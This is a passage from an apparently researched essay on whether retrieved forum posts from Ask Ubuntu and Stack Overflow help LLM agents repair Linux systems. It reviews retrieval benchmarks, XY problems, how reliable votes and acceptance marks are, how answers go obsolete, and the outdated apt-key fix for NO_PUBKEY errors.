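The test used 385 questions that GPT-4o had written as variations on questions already in the collection. Searching with a guessed answer (HyDE) and returning whole answers worked best, averaging 6.11 across the thresholds. Searching whole answers with the original question averaged 4.81 and found nothing at thresholds of 0.4 and above, because a question and its answer are fairly different texts. HyDE averaged 5.53 with sentences instead of whole answers.

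A high threshold keeps out poor matches but often leaves the model with no post to use. The best design found a post for fewer than 1 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.9, and for about 80 percent at 0.7. Lei and colleagues therefore started the search at 0.9 and lowered the threshold in steps of 0.1 until a post passed. They ran this version on 5,510 later questions that were not in the collection, and compared the generated answers with the ones the askers had accepted.

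| Threshold at which the search found a post | Questions | Generated answer | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 | 6.44 | 5.03 |
| 0.8 | 1,720 | 6.20 | 4.91 |
| 0.7 | 2,456 | 5.60 | 4.69 |
| 0.6 | 1,181 | 5.50 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 5.13 | 6.34 |

Overall, the generated answers averaged 5.76 and the accepted ones 5.04. The search found a post for every question only because the threshold kept falling until one passed. For nearly a quarter of the questions it fell below 0.7, and on those questions the generated answers scored worse than the accepted ones. If no post passes at 0.7, a troubleshooting agent could therefore collect more facts about the machine before using a command from a weak match.

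I don't think the table shows that the system beats human answers, because nobody ran the code and the scoring favors detail. In the paper's own example, the accepted answer recommended the easiest function for the job and got 5, while the generated answer listed several alternatives and got 7. Someone repairing a computer may prefer the accepted answer. The model's training data may also have included some of the questions, since they start in May 2023 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024.

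Lei and colleagues also compared four small models with and without retrieval on the 385 questions that had a close match in the collection. Llama's average score rose from 5.31 to 5.95. Granite and Mistral gained less than 0.2 points each, and Qwen3 lost 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In one failure, retrieval matched a question about curly-brace syntax in the web framework AngularJS to an answer about how to structure services, and two of the models wrote about services.

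HyDE also depends on the model being able to write something that roughly resembles the answer. Thakur and colleagues tested a similar method on their recent topics, searching with answers that GPT-4o wrote from memory. The combined search covered fewer facts with these answers than with the plain question on four of the five topics, and coverage for Angular fell from 71.9 to 58.2 percent. Having GPT-4o split the question into smaller ones worked better than the plain question on all five. For a fault that appeared with last month's update, splitting the question is probably the safer choice.

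Another drawback of a guessed answer to a system error is that it contains a diagnosis. If the model guesses that "No space left on device" means a full `/boot`, the search will favor posts about removing kernels. The agent may then treat those posts as confirmation, even though the search favored them because of the agent's own guess.

### Following links between questions

Banerjee, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Context Matters*, worked with posts from Ask Ubuntu, Server Fault and a Unix forum, which makes their study the closest of these to Linux repair. Their system retrieves old questions through a network of similar ones:

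1. It computes a vector for each old question and links any two whose cosine similarity is above 0.8.
2. It adds the new question to the network in the same way.
3. It ranks the old questions with personalized PageRank. This imagines a walker who follows links at random but, at each step, has a 15 percent chance of jumping back to the new question. Questions the walker visits often rank highest.
4. It takes the top two questions with their accepted answers.
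5. It extracts simple facts from them, such as "7-Zip is used to extract ISO files", and adds related facts from the public database Wikidata if both things they connect already appear in the posts.
6. A language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, writes an answer from all this.

The network can favor a question linked to several other relevant ones over a question that merely resembles the query. In one example, a server running Ubuntu 20.04 kept losing its connection after an update. Plain similarity search returned a question about general network troubleshooting tools, and the network returned one about rolling back an update. Banerjee and colleagues count this as an improvement because the result is more specific, but suggesting a rollback assumes that the update caused the fault, which an agent could have checked with the general tools.

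The old questions came from 2019 and 2020 and the test questions from 2021 to 2023, so the system had to answer from older posts, as an agent often must. On 203 Ask Ubuntu questions, it scored 0.840 on BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare an answer's words with those of the accepted answer. The same fine-tuned model scored 0.815 without retrieval and 0.833 with ordinary similarity search and the added facts, so the network itself contributed very little. BERTScore is also a poor way to judge fixes, because two commands that differ by one letter can have opposite effects and nearly the same score.

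Nine computer science students, three per site, each rated 50 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The most common rating was 4 for Ask Ubuntu and the Unix forum, and 5 for Server Fault. The students preferred the system's answers to those of a model without retrieval 58 percent of the time on Ask Ubuntu, 63 percent on the Unix forum and 53 percent on Server Fault. With at most 150 ratings per site, the margin of error is around 8 percentage points, so the preference is fairly clear for the Unix forum, borderline for Ask Ubuntu and absent for Server Fault.

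The paper's list of errors is more useful to someone building an agent, though it doesn't give their frequency. Banerjee and colleagues describe five types:

- The post is correct but answers a different question. Someone asks how to change the desktop environment, and the search returns steps for changing the wallpaper.
- The system confuses two similar names. A question about `chmod` gets an explanation of `chown`, which changes a file's owner.
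- The question has two parts and the answer covers one. A user wants to open the firewall for ssh and set up a file server, and gets only the firewall.
- The post is out of date. A question about upgrading to the latest Ubuntu gets the steps from 16.04 to 18.04.
- The post has no solution in it, only a comment from someone with the same error.

The last type wastes time but does no damage. Confusing `chmod` with `chown` is more serious for an agent with root privileges, because both commands will run without an error and the wrong one may lock a program out of its own files.

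### The right answer to a mistaken question

Even a good search can fail if the question rests on a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the user whose machine has run out of inodes asks the agent to remove old kernels. The agent can find a correct, current post and follow it exactly without fixing the error. Technical forums call this an XY problem, in which someone wants to solve Y, decides that X is the way to do it, and asks only about X.

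*XYBENCH* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,115 questions of this kind. Most are synthetic everyday questions, but 1,741 come from Stack Overflow and other Stack Exchange sites, including 19 from Ask Ubuntu and 36 from Unix & Linux. The researchers gave five models only the question, then used another model to check whether each response offered a solution to the underlying problem and whether it identified the misconception.

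On the 184 questions from sites other than Stack Overflow, the models identified the misconception in 46 to 63 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for accepted human answers. They mentioned a solution to the underlying problem in 46 to 64 percent, compared with 77 percent for the human answers. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The comparison also favors the humans, because Yerukola and colleagues found these questions by looking for threads in which somebody had already noticed and mentioned an XY problem. Few of the questions came from Ask Ubuntu, so the result is weak evidence about that site in particular.

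The models did better at recognizing a good response than at writing one. On the same questions, when offered a literal answer and one that addressed the real problem, they picked the second 61 to 79 percent of the time. Retrieval might therefore help if it showed the model a thread in which someone had already pointed out the mistake, but the experiment didn't test this. The search would also have to find that thread, and the harness would have to include its comments.

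An agent can also create an XY problem itself by turning an observation into a diagnosis before it searches. *ASTRA* (2026), a system for resolving support tickets, has a prompt designed to prevent this when a model reads logs from wireless network equipment. Every finding must quote a log line. The model must not invent error codes or speculate about causes in the code, and if the logs don't show the root cause, it should reply that the cause is "not determinable from logs alone". A model may not follow the prompt, but on the Fedora laptop, an agent that kept to these rules would have searched for "failed to enqueue rx buf: -28" rather than for a memory shortage.

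## Whether retrieved posts raise the rate of correct solutions

A relevant post is useful only if it lets the agent solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Researchers can measure this by giving one model the same tasks with and without posts and running its answers. Few studies do all of this. UbuntuWorld's developers tested their agent with and without forum data, but the benefit they found was faster learning. Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o score the answers instead of running them, and GPT-4o agreed only moderately with two people who rated 54 pairs of those answers.

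### Stack Overflow posts on programming tests

*CODERAG-BENCH* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison, though the models it tested are now old. Its search collection held 23.5 million Stack Overflow posts, along with library documentation, tutorials, GitHub files and worked solutions to programming problems. For each problem, the search returned the closest documents, and the model received the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. The model then wrote one Python program, which had to pass a set of tests.

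The problems in this part came from three sets. HumanEval has 164 short exercises like those common in job interviews, ODEX has 945 problems that involve 79 libraries, and RepoEval has 373 problems that each require writing a function missing from a larger project. The table gives the percentage that GPT-4o solved.

| Documents added | HumanEval | ODEX | RepoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 44.6 | 32.4 |
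| Stack Overflow posts | 91.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| Library documentation | 90.9 | 47.6 | 27.8 |
| Tutorials | 90.2 | 44.2 | 28.7 |
| GitHub files | 84.8 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
| Worked solutions | 94.5 | 49.2 | 35.4 |

The retrieved posts helped GPT-4o solve about 26 more HumanEval problems. Wang and colleagues read some of the retrieved texts and found that many posts and tutorials were "about the same programming problem" as the test, so these texts could contain the answer.

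That can't be the whole explanation, because library documentation, which describes functions rather than interview exercises, helped almost as much. Perhaps almost any extra text helped GPT-4o here, for instance by changing the form of its replies. Results from a smaller model, StarCoder2, give some support for this. With the same search method, documentation lowered StarCoder2's HumanEval score from 31.7 to 24.4 percent, so it probably contained little that was useful for these exercises. Posts instead raised the score to 36.0 percent, a much smaller gain than GPT-4o's.

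GPT-4o solved about 41 fewer ODEX problems when given the retrieved posts, which is odd because Wang and colleagues list Stack Overflow among the reference sources for that test. They suspect that strong models have memorised the common Python libraries and so need retrieval less. The posts came from RedPajama, a public collection of training data for language models, so GPT-4o may also have seen many of them already.

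The 500-token limit may have caused some of the harm, because when a document starts with the question, the model may get the asker's broken code without the answer that corrects it. A troubleshooting harness can avoid this by shortening the question and passing on the full answer.

GPT-4o scored far higher on RepoEval, reaching 62.2 percent, when it was given code from the project it was working on. Adding outside documents to that code lowered the score to 54.2 percent. For an agent repairing a computer, the closest equivalent to the project's code is the machine's logs and configuration, so the agent should probably read those first and add posts sparingly.

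### Two tools built on Stack Overflow

Mansur, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RAGFix*, used posts to repair programs, which is closer to troubleshooting than writing new programs is. Their benchmark, HumanEvalFix, contains 164 Python functions, each with a bug. The model first describes up to three algorithms that a correct version might use, in fewer than twelve words each. The system looks for a stored Stack Overflow post that matches each description. If none is close enough, it searches Google, adds the new posts to its store and tries again, up to three times. The model then gets the buggy function with one to three posts, and its repair has to pass the tests.

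With retrieved posts, the share of working repairs rose from 41.4 to 51.2 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 72.5 to 78.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the model with posts also had instructions to explain its fix step by step and trace the test cases through the code, while the baseline was a plain request. Reasoning step by step often helps with bugs, so the posts may account for only part of the gain, or none of it.

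The evidence for StackRAG, a tool that answers developers' questions, is much more limited. *StackRAG Agent* (Abrahamyan and Fard, 2024) describes the tool, which is built on GPT-4. It turns a developer's question into short search queries, retrieves accepted answers and up to two others for each question it finds, and gives the model the three most useful results. If the results fail a check for sufficient evidence, the tool starts again with new queries.

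Three developers rated answers from StackRAG and plain GPT-4 to three questions on a scale of 1 to 5. StackRAG averaged 4.66 for correctness and GPT-4 averaged 4.22. Each system received nine ratings, so their totals differed by four points. The developers also liked the links in StackRAG's answers, so they could probably tell which system had written each answer. Nobody ran any code, so the trial is mostly evidence that the developers liked the answers.

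### Agents with and without search

Later studies tested agents that run commands, read the errors and try again. In *CompileAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an agent compile 100 popular C and C++ projects from source code in Ubuntu 22.04 containers. This involves much of the same work as fixing an Ubuntu machine, such as finding missing packages and resolving version conflicts. One of the agent's tools was a Google search, and the agent was told to favor reliable sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow.

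With GPT-4o as its model, the agent compiled 89 projects with the search tool and 84 without it. This difference is small, and Hu and colleagues report only one result for each version. Even if the two runs differed on only five projects, chance would favor the same version in all five about one time in sixteen. The agent searched only 0.61 times per project on average, because it first tried to fix each error itself. Removing a different tool, in which several models discuss an error, reduced the number of compiled projects by 18.

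Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, argue that testing on popular projects makes compiling look too easy. They picked projects at random from GitHub and kept the 148 that human experts could compile, most of them little known. CompileAgent compiled only about half of these. They gave their own agent a retrieval step that starts from the project's README file and follows links to the developers' build instructions, rather than to forum posts. For 39 projects, these instructions were outside the code repository. The table gives the percentage of projects for which the agent produced every expected program file.

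| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 53.0 | +14.5 |
| o3-mini | 48.0 | 63.1 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4 | 58.1 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 57.4 | 34.2 | −23.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.8 | 60.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.1 | 67.6 | +3.5 |

GPT-4o's 53.0 is the average of three runs that ranged from 45.6 to 58.8. With that much variation, the three smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Qwen3 Coder's drop is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model specialised in code may be worse at understanding documentation.

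Zhang and colleagues also gave o3-mini the correct instructions directly, which raised its success rate to 68.2 percent, so even with perfect retrieval the agent failed on nearly a third of the projects. Its most common failures involved missing packages and mismatched versions. People often ask about these problems on Ask Ubuntu, so forum posts might have helped, but they didn't test this.

Fixes recorded from an agent's earlier runs may help more than forum posts. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that sets up Python projects in Ubuntu containers. The agent succeeded on 92 of 100 projects when it could use a store of such fixes, and on 82 without it. Language models judged success, but they had to run commands to support their verdicts. Each stored fix lists the error, the systems it applies to and how often it has worked. Few forum posts include all of this, so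 the ten-point gain is weak evidence of how much Ask Ubuntu would help.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test of web search. Its 500 programming tasks come from 246 GitHub projects, and many need information from outside the project. Eight models attempted the tasks once with web search and once without, with otherwise the same tools and step limit. In the runs with search, the models also had instructions on how to use what they found. The changes below are averages over the eight models.

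| Kind of task | Tasks | Average change (points) | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that need scientific or engineering knowledge | 72 | +3.4 | 6 | 1 |
| Fixes that depend on other projects | 200 | +1.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Adapting code to a new library version | 178 | +1.3 | 5 | 3 |
| Writing a project from a description | 50 | +0.6 | 5 | 3 |

Seven of the eight models had a higher overall score with search, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. Searching more often didn't reliably help.

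In one case, an agent had to fix a testing tool that used an old version of the web framework Django. The agent could easily have checked which version was installed, but it assumed a newer one, searched for information about that version and applied a pattern that broke the tests. An agent on Ubuntu 22.04 could make the same mistake by following instructions for 24.04.

Chen and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the prompt. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.4 scored 48.5 with the default prompt and 56.7 with instructions to use search as part of its coding. It made about 2.8 times as many web searches with the new prompt. GPT-5.4 could search in both cases, so the gain measures the effect of the instructions rather than of search access. The result suggests that giving an agent a search tool is not enough to make it use the tool well.

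These results may understate how much search can help with troubleshooting. Chen and colleagues blocked the pages that contained the original fix, because copying it would defeat the purpose of the test, but someone with a broken computer would want to find exactly such a page. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, similarly penalises agents that fetch task solutions from the internet. Its entries also differ in prompts, software versions and budgets, so comparing them can't show how much search helps.

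### What the model already knows

Posts can rescue a task that the model would have failed, but they can also spoil one that it would have solved. Let p be the share of tasks the model solves alone, g the chance that posts rescue a failure, and h the chance that they spoil a success. The change in the success rate is then

(1 − p) · g − p · h

As an invented example, suppose posts lead the model to solve 20 percent of the tasks it would fail alone (g) and to fail 5 percent of those it would solve alone (h). If the model solves 40 percent of tasks alone, posts raise that rate by 10 points. If it solves 90 percent, they lower the rate by 2.5 points, because there are few failures to fix and many successes to lose. The break-even point is 80 percent. The same posts can therefore help with rare faults and hurt with common ones. A current model can already fix a held apt-get lock, for example,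 so a post about one would mostly just distract it.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on the ODEX problems that use the 20 rarest libraries. With the correct documentation, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.7 to 27.6 percent on these problems but fell from 44.6 to 44.2 percent on ODEX as a whole. That fits the prediction, but the subset is tiny. All the published scores on it are multiples of 1/29, so it probably has 29 problems, and GPT-4o's gain would be two of them. Eight of the ten models improved on the subset and none got worse, which is more convincing. *BeyondSWE* also supports the idea, since search helped most with specialised scientific and engineering software.

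Search added only 1.3 points when agents had to adapt code to a new library version, another case where retrieval should help. The gain may have been small because the new version was already installed in the test environment, so the agents could read its code. Some of the updates may also have been old enough for the models to know them. Forums have the added problem that few posts exist about a new fault.

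Some faults are local, such as one caused by a forgotten edit to a configuration file. The model can't have learned about that edit in training, and a forum post can describe it only if somebody else made the same change. A post may still help the agent find the right file, but the agent then needs information from the machine itself, much as GPT-4o needed the project's own code on RepoEval.

Stronger models gain less from retrieval in *Build-Bench* and *RAGFix*, roughly, but not in *BeyondSWE*. There, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score of the eight models without search and also gained the most from search, although only by 2.6 points. Stronger models fail less often, but they may also be better at recognizing useful pages and ignoring bad ones. Whether a model can already fix the particular fault without retrieval probably matters more than its overall strength.

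An agent usually can't tell in advance whether a retrieved post will help, but it can try its own fix first and search only if that fails, as CompileAgent does. This prevents a post from spoiling a fix that would have worked. The method works only if the agent can reliably test whether a fix succeeded and the first attempt doesn't make the machine worse. If a command is hard to undo, searching before running anything makes more sense.

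### No direct test on Ubuntu repair

No published experiment appears to have compared how many broken Ubuntu machines an agent can repair with and without access to Ask Ubuntu. The compilation studies come closest, but they start from a fresh container. A real machine has years of upgrades and manual changes behind it, and the agent can't simply discard it after a mistake. Based on results from related tasks, I would guess that access gives a strong model a small average gain, mostly on unusual faults that somebody has already solved.

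*Searching Ubuntu Knowledge bases with LLMs*, a discussion on Ubuntu's community site, provides anecdotal evidence. A user describes loading thousands of old Ubuntu Forums threads into a search index on a desktop computer, then giving two recent Ask Ubuntu questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of the model DeepSeek-R1. The user reported that "it kinda works" but warned against drawing conclusions from it.

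One question was about installing MythTV, a program for recording television. A reader thought the suggested steps were mostly right, but noticed that the model had named the database `mythtv` when MythTV calls it `mythconverg`. The other question was about a graphics card that kept disappearing from the system. The asker had an RTX 4070 Ti and kernel 6.8, but the model's reasoning described an RTX 3080, kernel 5.18 and a user in Singapore who ran Apache, Redis and MySQL. None of this was in the question, yet the final answer suggested turning off some of those services. The details may have come from another thread, or the model may have made them up. The user didn't try the same questions without the threads, so we can't tell which.

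## How often forum answers are right, and how they go out of date

An agent that has found a relevant post still has to decide how far to trust it. On Ask Ubuntu, it can consider the asker's acceptance mark, the score, the dates and the comments, though none of these is a test of the command.

### What acceptance and votes measure

An asker who accepts an answer is reporting that it worked on one machine, and nobody checks the report. The asker may have tried three fixes at once and credited the wrong one. In a discussion on Meta Stack Exchange, one user admitted accepting a few answers just because someone had tried to help. People also tend to stop looking for a better answer once one is accepted, since the question is then less likely to get further attention, according to Meta Stack Exchange's advice to askers.

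A missing acceptance mark means even less. Stack Overflow (2021) counted how often visitors copied text from its posts. One answer had almost 5,000 up-votes but no acceptance mark, possibly because the asker had not visited the site since 2010. Accepted answers were copied more often, about seven times each against five for other answers, so the mark is somewhat useful. But about 52 percent of all copies came from answers without the mark, which an agent would miss if it read only accepted answers.

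A score combines many people's opinions, but voters can see what others have chosen. According to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), Gantayat and colleagues found in 2015 that once an asker accepted an answer, voters favored it over answers whose scores had been similar or higher. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) describes a similar pattern across Stack Exchange, which grew stronger as a question collected more answers. The correlation between score and acceptance was weak, at 0.1 to 0.2. Askers seemed to rely more than voters on shortcuts such as the order of the answers, so the paper suggests that a high score may be the better sign of quality.

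Ask Ubuntu and Unix & Linux stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top of the page in autumn 2021, while Super User kept pinning it, according to the list on Meta Stack Exchange. The first answer on an Ask Ubuntu page is therefore normally the one with the highest score, which is often old. Votes don't expire, and readers who start at the top of the page vote on the top answer first.

On Stack Overflow's discussion site, a user named chux proposed counting this year's votes in full, last year's at 90 percent, those from the year before at 80 percent, and so on. Suppose an old answer received 90 votes a year from 2012 to 2021 and then none, while a newer one received 40 a year from 2024 to 2026. Their raw scores are 900 and 120. In 2026, chux's rule would give:

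Old answer: 90 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 135

Newer answer: 40 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8) = 108

The gap almost closes, but the old answer still ranks first. If the newer answer keeps getting 40 votes a year, it will overtake the old one in 2027. An agent with a stored copy of the site could do this calculation, because the bulk releases include the votes.

### Tests of the answers themselves

The most direct test of code in forum answers is to run it. *Executability of Python Snippets in Stack Overflow* (Hossain, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2019) tested Python snippets from SOTorrent, a public collection of Stack Overflow posts and their edit histories, and found that 27.92 percent ran with minor adjustments. A snippet that fails to run can still be a good answer, since it may be two lines from the middle of a program. Running also doesn't prove that a snippet solved anybody's problem. Answers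 whose snippets ran were not significantly more or less likely to be accepted, so an agent can't use the acceptance mark to tell whether code will run unchanged. Shell commands on Ask Ubuntu are more often complete in one line, so a larger share of them would probably run.

User surveys give a rougher picture. In *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), 66 percent of 89 Stack Overflow visitors reported having had a problem with code they reused from the site. One bad snippet in a whole career would be enough for a visitor to answer yes, so the figure doesn't measure the share of answers that are bad.

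In March 2021, Stack Overflow asked 963 users how often they came across defects in accepted answers. For answers that no longer worked because a language or framework had changed, the most common reply was "sometimes", closely followed by "rarely". For code that was generally broken, the most common reply was "rarely", by a wide margin. Users apparently noticed outdated answers more often than answers that had never worked.

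These results don't give an error rate for commands on Ask Ubuntu. They concern programming, and the only study that ran any code didn't check whether it solved the asker's problem.

### Obsolete answers on Stack Overflow

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for answers that no longer held for current software. They searched readers' comments in an August 2017 copy of the site for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date". They dropped a thread if the same word appeared in the question or an answer, because the thread might then be about something obsolete. This left 52,177 answers.

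Zhang and colleagues manually checked 669 answers that the method had flagged as obsolete and found that 167 were not, so the method was right about 75 percent of the time. They then sampled more answers until they had 669 that were obsolete.

Of the 52,177 answers flagged as obsolete, 58.4 percent were flagged within 24 hours of posting, so they were probably obsolete from the start. For example, someone recommended a class in Microsoft's .NET framework, and three minutes later another user pointed out that it was obsolete and named its replacement. Of the 669 confirmed cases, users later updated the answer in 20.5 percent, after 119 days on average, and added a new answer in 6.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker moved the acceptance mark to another answer, although 44.1 percent of the flagged answers had it.

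All of these are shares of the answers flagged as obsolete, not of all answers. Stack Overflow had about 23 million answers at the time, and roughly 0.2 percent of them were flagged. The share was highest for the tag node.js, a JavaScript system, at only 0.36 percent.

The true share must be higher, because an answer counted as obsolete only if someone left a comment containing one of four expressions. The 58.4 percent is also probably too high for obsolete answers as a whole. A new answer has attentive readers, including the asker and people writing competing answers. Someone who finds seven years later that it doesn't work may close the page without commenting.

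Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that did not depend on comments. They looked at answers that mentioned RFCs, which are numbered documents, many of them defining internet protocols. An official list shows which RFCs have been replaced by newer ones. Of the 21,591 answers they found, 10,793, or nearly half, mentioned an RFC that had been replaced, and users had updated only 611 of those. An answer can mention a replaced RFC and still give good advice, so the actual error rate is far lower than half. But the result suggests that readers' complaints identify only a small share of outdated answers.

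The data from Zhang and colleagues is now nine years old, and the shares they measured may have risen or fallen since 2017. Findings from Stack Overflow can change as users edit the posts. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of the security of Stack Overflow code on newer data and got significantly different results for four. One snippet from January 2013 had three known flaws and no edits by December 2018, but someone had fixed two of the flaws by July 2020.

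### How a Linux fix ages

Most of the obsolete answers in Zhang and colleagues' sample went out of date because libraries or programming languages changed. On Ask Ubuntu, answers can go out of date when the operating system changes, and an agent that follows an old answer may not get an error.

A changed package name is easy to notice. The command `sudo apt-get install python-pip` installed Python's package manager for years, but Ubuntu 20.04 dropped that package along with most of Python 2. The command now fails with "Unable to locate package", and the agent can look for the current name, `python3-pip`.

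A replaced tool can be harder to notice. Since 17.10, Ubuntu has used Netplan to configure the network on new installations, but many older answers tell readers to edit `/etc/network/interfaces`. An agent can create or edit that file without any error, but nothing reads it on a standard installation. The agent may then conclude that it got the settings wrong and keep changing them.

After a release reaches the end of its life, Ubuntu eventually moves its packages to an archive server. An install command that was correct for that release then fails, even on a machine that hasn't changed, until someone updates the download address.

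Old answers can also be the right ones. Zhang and colleagues classed 63.8 percent of the obsolete answers they studied as "legacy", meaning they still worked for people with older versions. A server that still runs Ubuntu 16.04 may need an answer from 2016, and an agent that always prefers recent posts could break it by applying a newer one.

### An old cure for a missing key

Apt downloads packages from repositories, and it checks a digital signature on each repository's index to make sure that nobody has tampered with it. For this it needs the repository's public key. If the key is missing, apt prints an error that ends with `NO_PUBKEY` and the key's ID. Agmenor, in *How do I fix the GPG error NO_PUBKEY*, asked Ask Ubuntu's users for a way to fix this without a terminal. A copy of the thread from late 2025 has 16 answers. The top one, with 929 points, originally recommended these two commands,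 with the missing key's ID in place of `<PUBKEY>`:

`sudo apt-key adv --keyserver keyserver.ubuntu.com --recv-keys <PUBKEY>`

`sudo apt-get update`

The first command downloads the key and adds it to a collection that apt trusts for every repository, and the second refreshes the package index. In April 2020 a reader commented that the answer still worked on "Ubuntu 16". In August 2022 another reader, on 22.04, got the warning "apt-key is deprecated", which means that apt's developers advise against the command and may remove it. In March and April 2023 two readers, one of them on 22.04, reported that the answer didn't work for them.

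The answer now opens with a notice that it was valid for 20.04 and earlier. A newer method follows, which saves the key in its own file under `/etc/apt/keyrings` and names that file in the repository's entry with the `signed-by` option. Apt then trusts the key for that repository only, which is safer. The old commands remain further down, under the heading "Original answer". A program that extracts only the commands could still run the old ones, and a copy of the site from before the edit doesn't contain the notice.

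The thread also shows why an agent can't just take the answer written for the newest release. One answer, titled "Updated version (Ubuntu 22.04 LTS)", has three points and looks like the best match for a 22.04 machine. But its command for saving the key won't work as printed:

`sudo gpg -a --export <PUBKEY> /etc/apt/keyrings/<your-keyfile-name>.gpg`

The command lacks the option that tells gpg, the program that handles the keys, to write to a file. Gpg treats the path as the name of a second key and prints the first key on the screen, so it never creates the file. A reader criticised this answer in 2023, but for its security rather than for the missing option.

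Companies' support pages also go out of date. cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, still recommended the apt-key command in July 2026 on its page *Ubuntu 22 GPG error*. The page was closed to comments, so readers couldn't post a correction there. A help page on Launchpad, a site for developing and distributing Ubuntu software, gives the same fix for releases from 2008 and 2009.

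cPanel's advice and the complaints on Ask Ubuntu could both be accurate. On 22.04, apt-key prints its warning but can still add a key. If the repository's entry already contains `signed-by`, however, apt looks for the key only in the named file, and adding it with apt-key changes nothing.

The agent can check this on the machine. `command -v apt-key` shows whether the command still exists, and `man apt-key`, if the manual page is installed, gives its official status for that release. The entries in `/etc/apt/sources.list` and `/etc/apt/sources.list.d` show whether the repository uses `signed-by`. If it does, the agent should also check that apt can read the key file, because an unreadable file causes the same error, according to an answer with only 11 points. Two readers confirmed that this had been their problem, and a third had a similar problem with the directory, so the original commands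 in the 929-point answer would not have helped them.

### What comments add

Comments contain much of what an agent needs to judge an old answer. Of the complaints Zhang and colleagues checked, 44.8 percent included a solution, 27.4 percent included a version, and 21.4 percent contained no evidence. People who had never posted in the thread before made 38.2 percent of the complaints, and the answer's own author made only 24.3 percent. In Stack Overflow's 2021 survey of users, comments and notices on the answer came joint first among ten ways to recognise an outdated answer, and the vote total came last.

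Many corrections appear only in the comments. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, cite earlier research finding that nearly a third of useful comments never lead to an edit. They built a tool, AUTOCOMBAT, that rewrites an answer using its comments and, if necessary, the question. They tested several models on 790 Stack Overflow answers that people had already revised in response to comments.

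The models first had to separate useful comments from thanks, jokes and side discussions. This was hardest for answers with 6 to 13 comments, where GPT-5 found 99 percent of the useful comments but also marked about two-thirds of the others as useful. The tool uses DeepSeek-V3.1, which found 92 percent of the useful comments and wrongly marked about 35 percent of the others. Its rewritten answers kept the full intent of the human revision in 85 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the number of comments.

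This doesn't show that the new answers were correct, because Bappon and colleagues compared them with the human edits and did not run the code. They also removed the comments that nobody had acted on, which may have included bad suggestions. The tool's prompt tells the model not to judge technical correctness and to apply a requested change even if it appears wrong. If two comments conflict, the model must follow the later one. That may be acceptable for a draft that a person will read, but a troubleshooting agent should treat a comment as a claim to check, especially if it contains a command.

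The absence of complaints is weak evidence, particularly on a page with few readers. In the 2018 survey, 56 percent of the visitors never reported problems with reused code back to the post. Suppose that 20 percent of old answers fail on the current release, and that only failing answers attract complaints. If a failing answer on a busy page has an 80 percent chance of a complaint, the chance that an answer without one fails is

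0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5 percent

On a quiet page, where the chance of a complaint is only 10 percent, the result is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 percent

The numbers are invented, but many unusual faults are on quiet pages, and there an agent learns almost nothing from the silence.

### Answers from the model's own memory

A model that answers without searching can also be out of date. *APILOT* (2024) describes a tool that catches outdated programming functions in code written by models. It keeps a list of these functions and parses the code to distinguish uses of a function from mentions of its name in text. A harness could keep a similar list of retired Linux commands, such as apt-key, and check commands from both posts and the model against it.

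Early comparisons of models with human answers are now mostly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested. In *Do LLMs Consider Security*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave 300 Stack Overflow questions containing insecure code to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models warned about the problem in only 12.6 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. When they did, they often explained the causes and fixes more fully than people on the site had.

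Newer comparisons have mixed results. Generated answers did better in the one by Lei and colleagues, though their system had posts to work from, and human answers did better in the one by Yerukola and colleagues. Language models judged the answers in both studies without running them, so neither study shows whether a current model's own fix is more likely to work than a forum's.

Unlike a post from 2012, a model can adapt its answer to the release and package versions it is given. But its answer has no date, score or comments from people who tried it. The two sources also aren't independent, because models are trained on public text that includes Stack Exchange posts, many of which contain the apt-key command. If a model proposes the same command as an old post, that may only be because it was trained on that post or others like it.

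### Reading a thread on a newer machine

Suppose an agent on Ubuntu 24.04 gets the `NO_PUBKEY` error and finds Agmenor's thread. It can see from the dates which answers predate its release, but not which of those have stopped working. The top answer's 929 points show that it helped a lot of people at some time, without showing when or whether their errors had the same cause as the agent's. The most useful evidence is the notice about 20.04 and the comments that name a release, because the agent can compare them with its own system.

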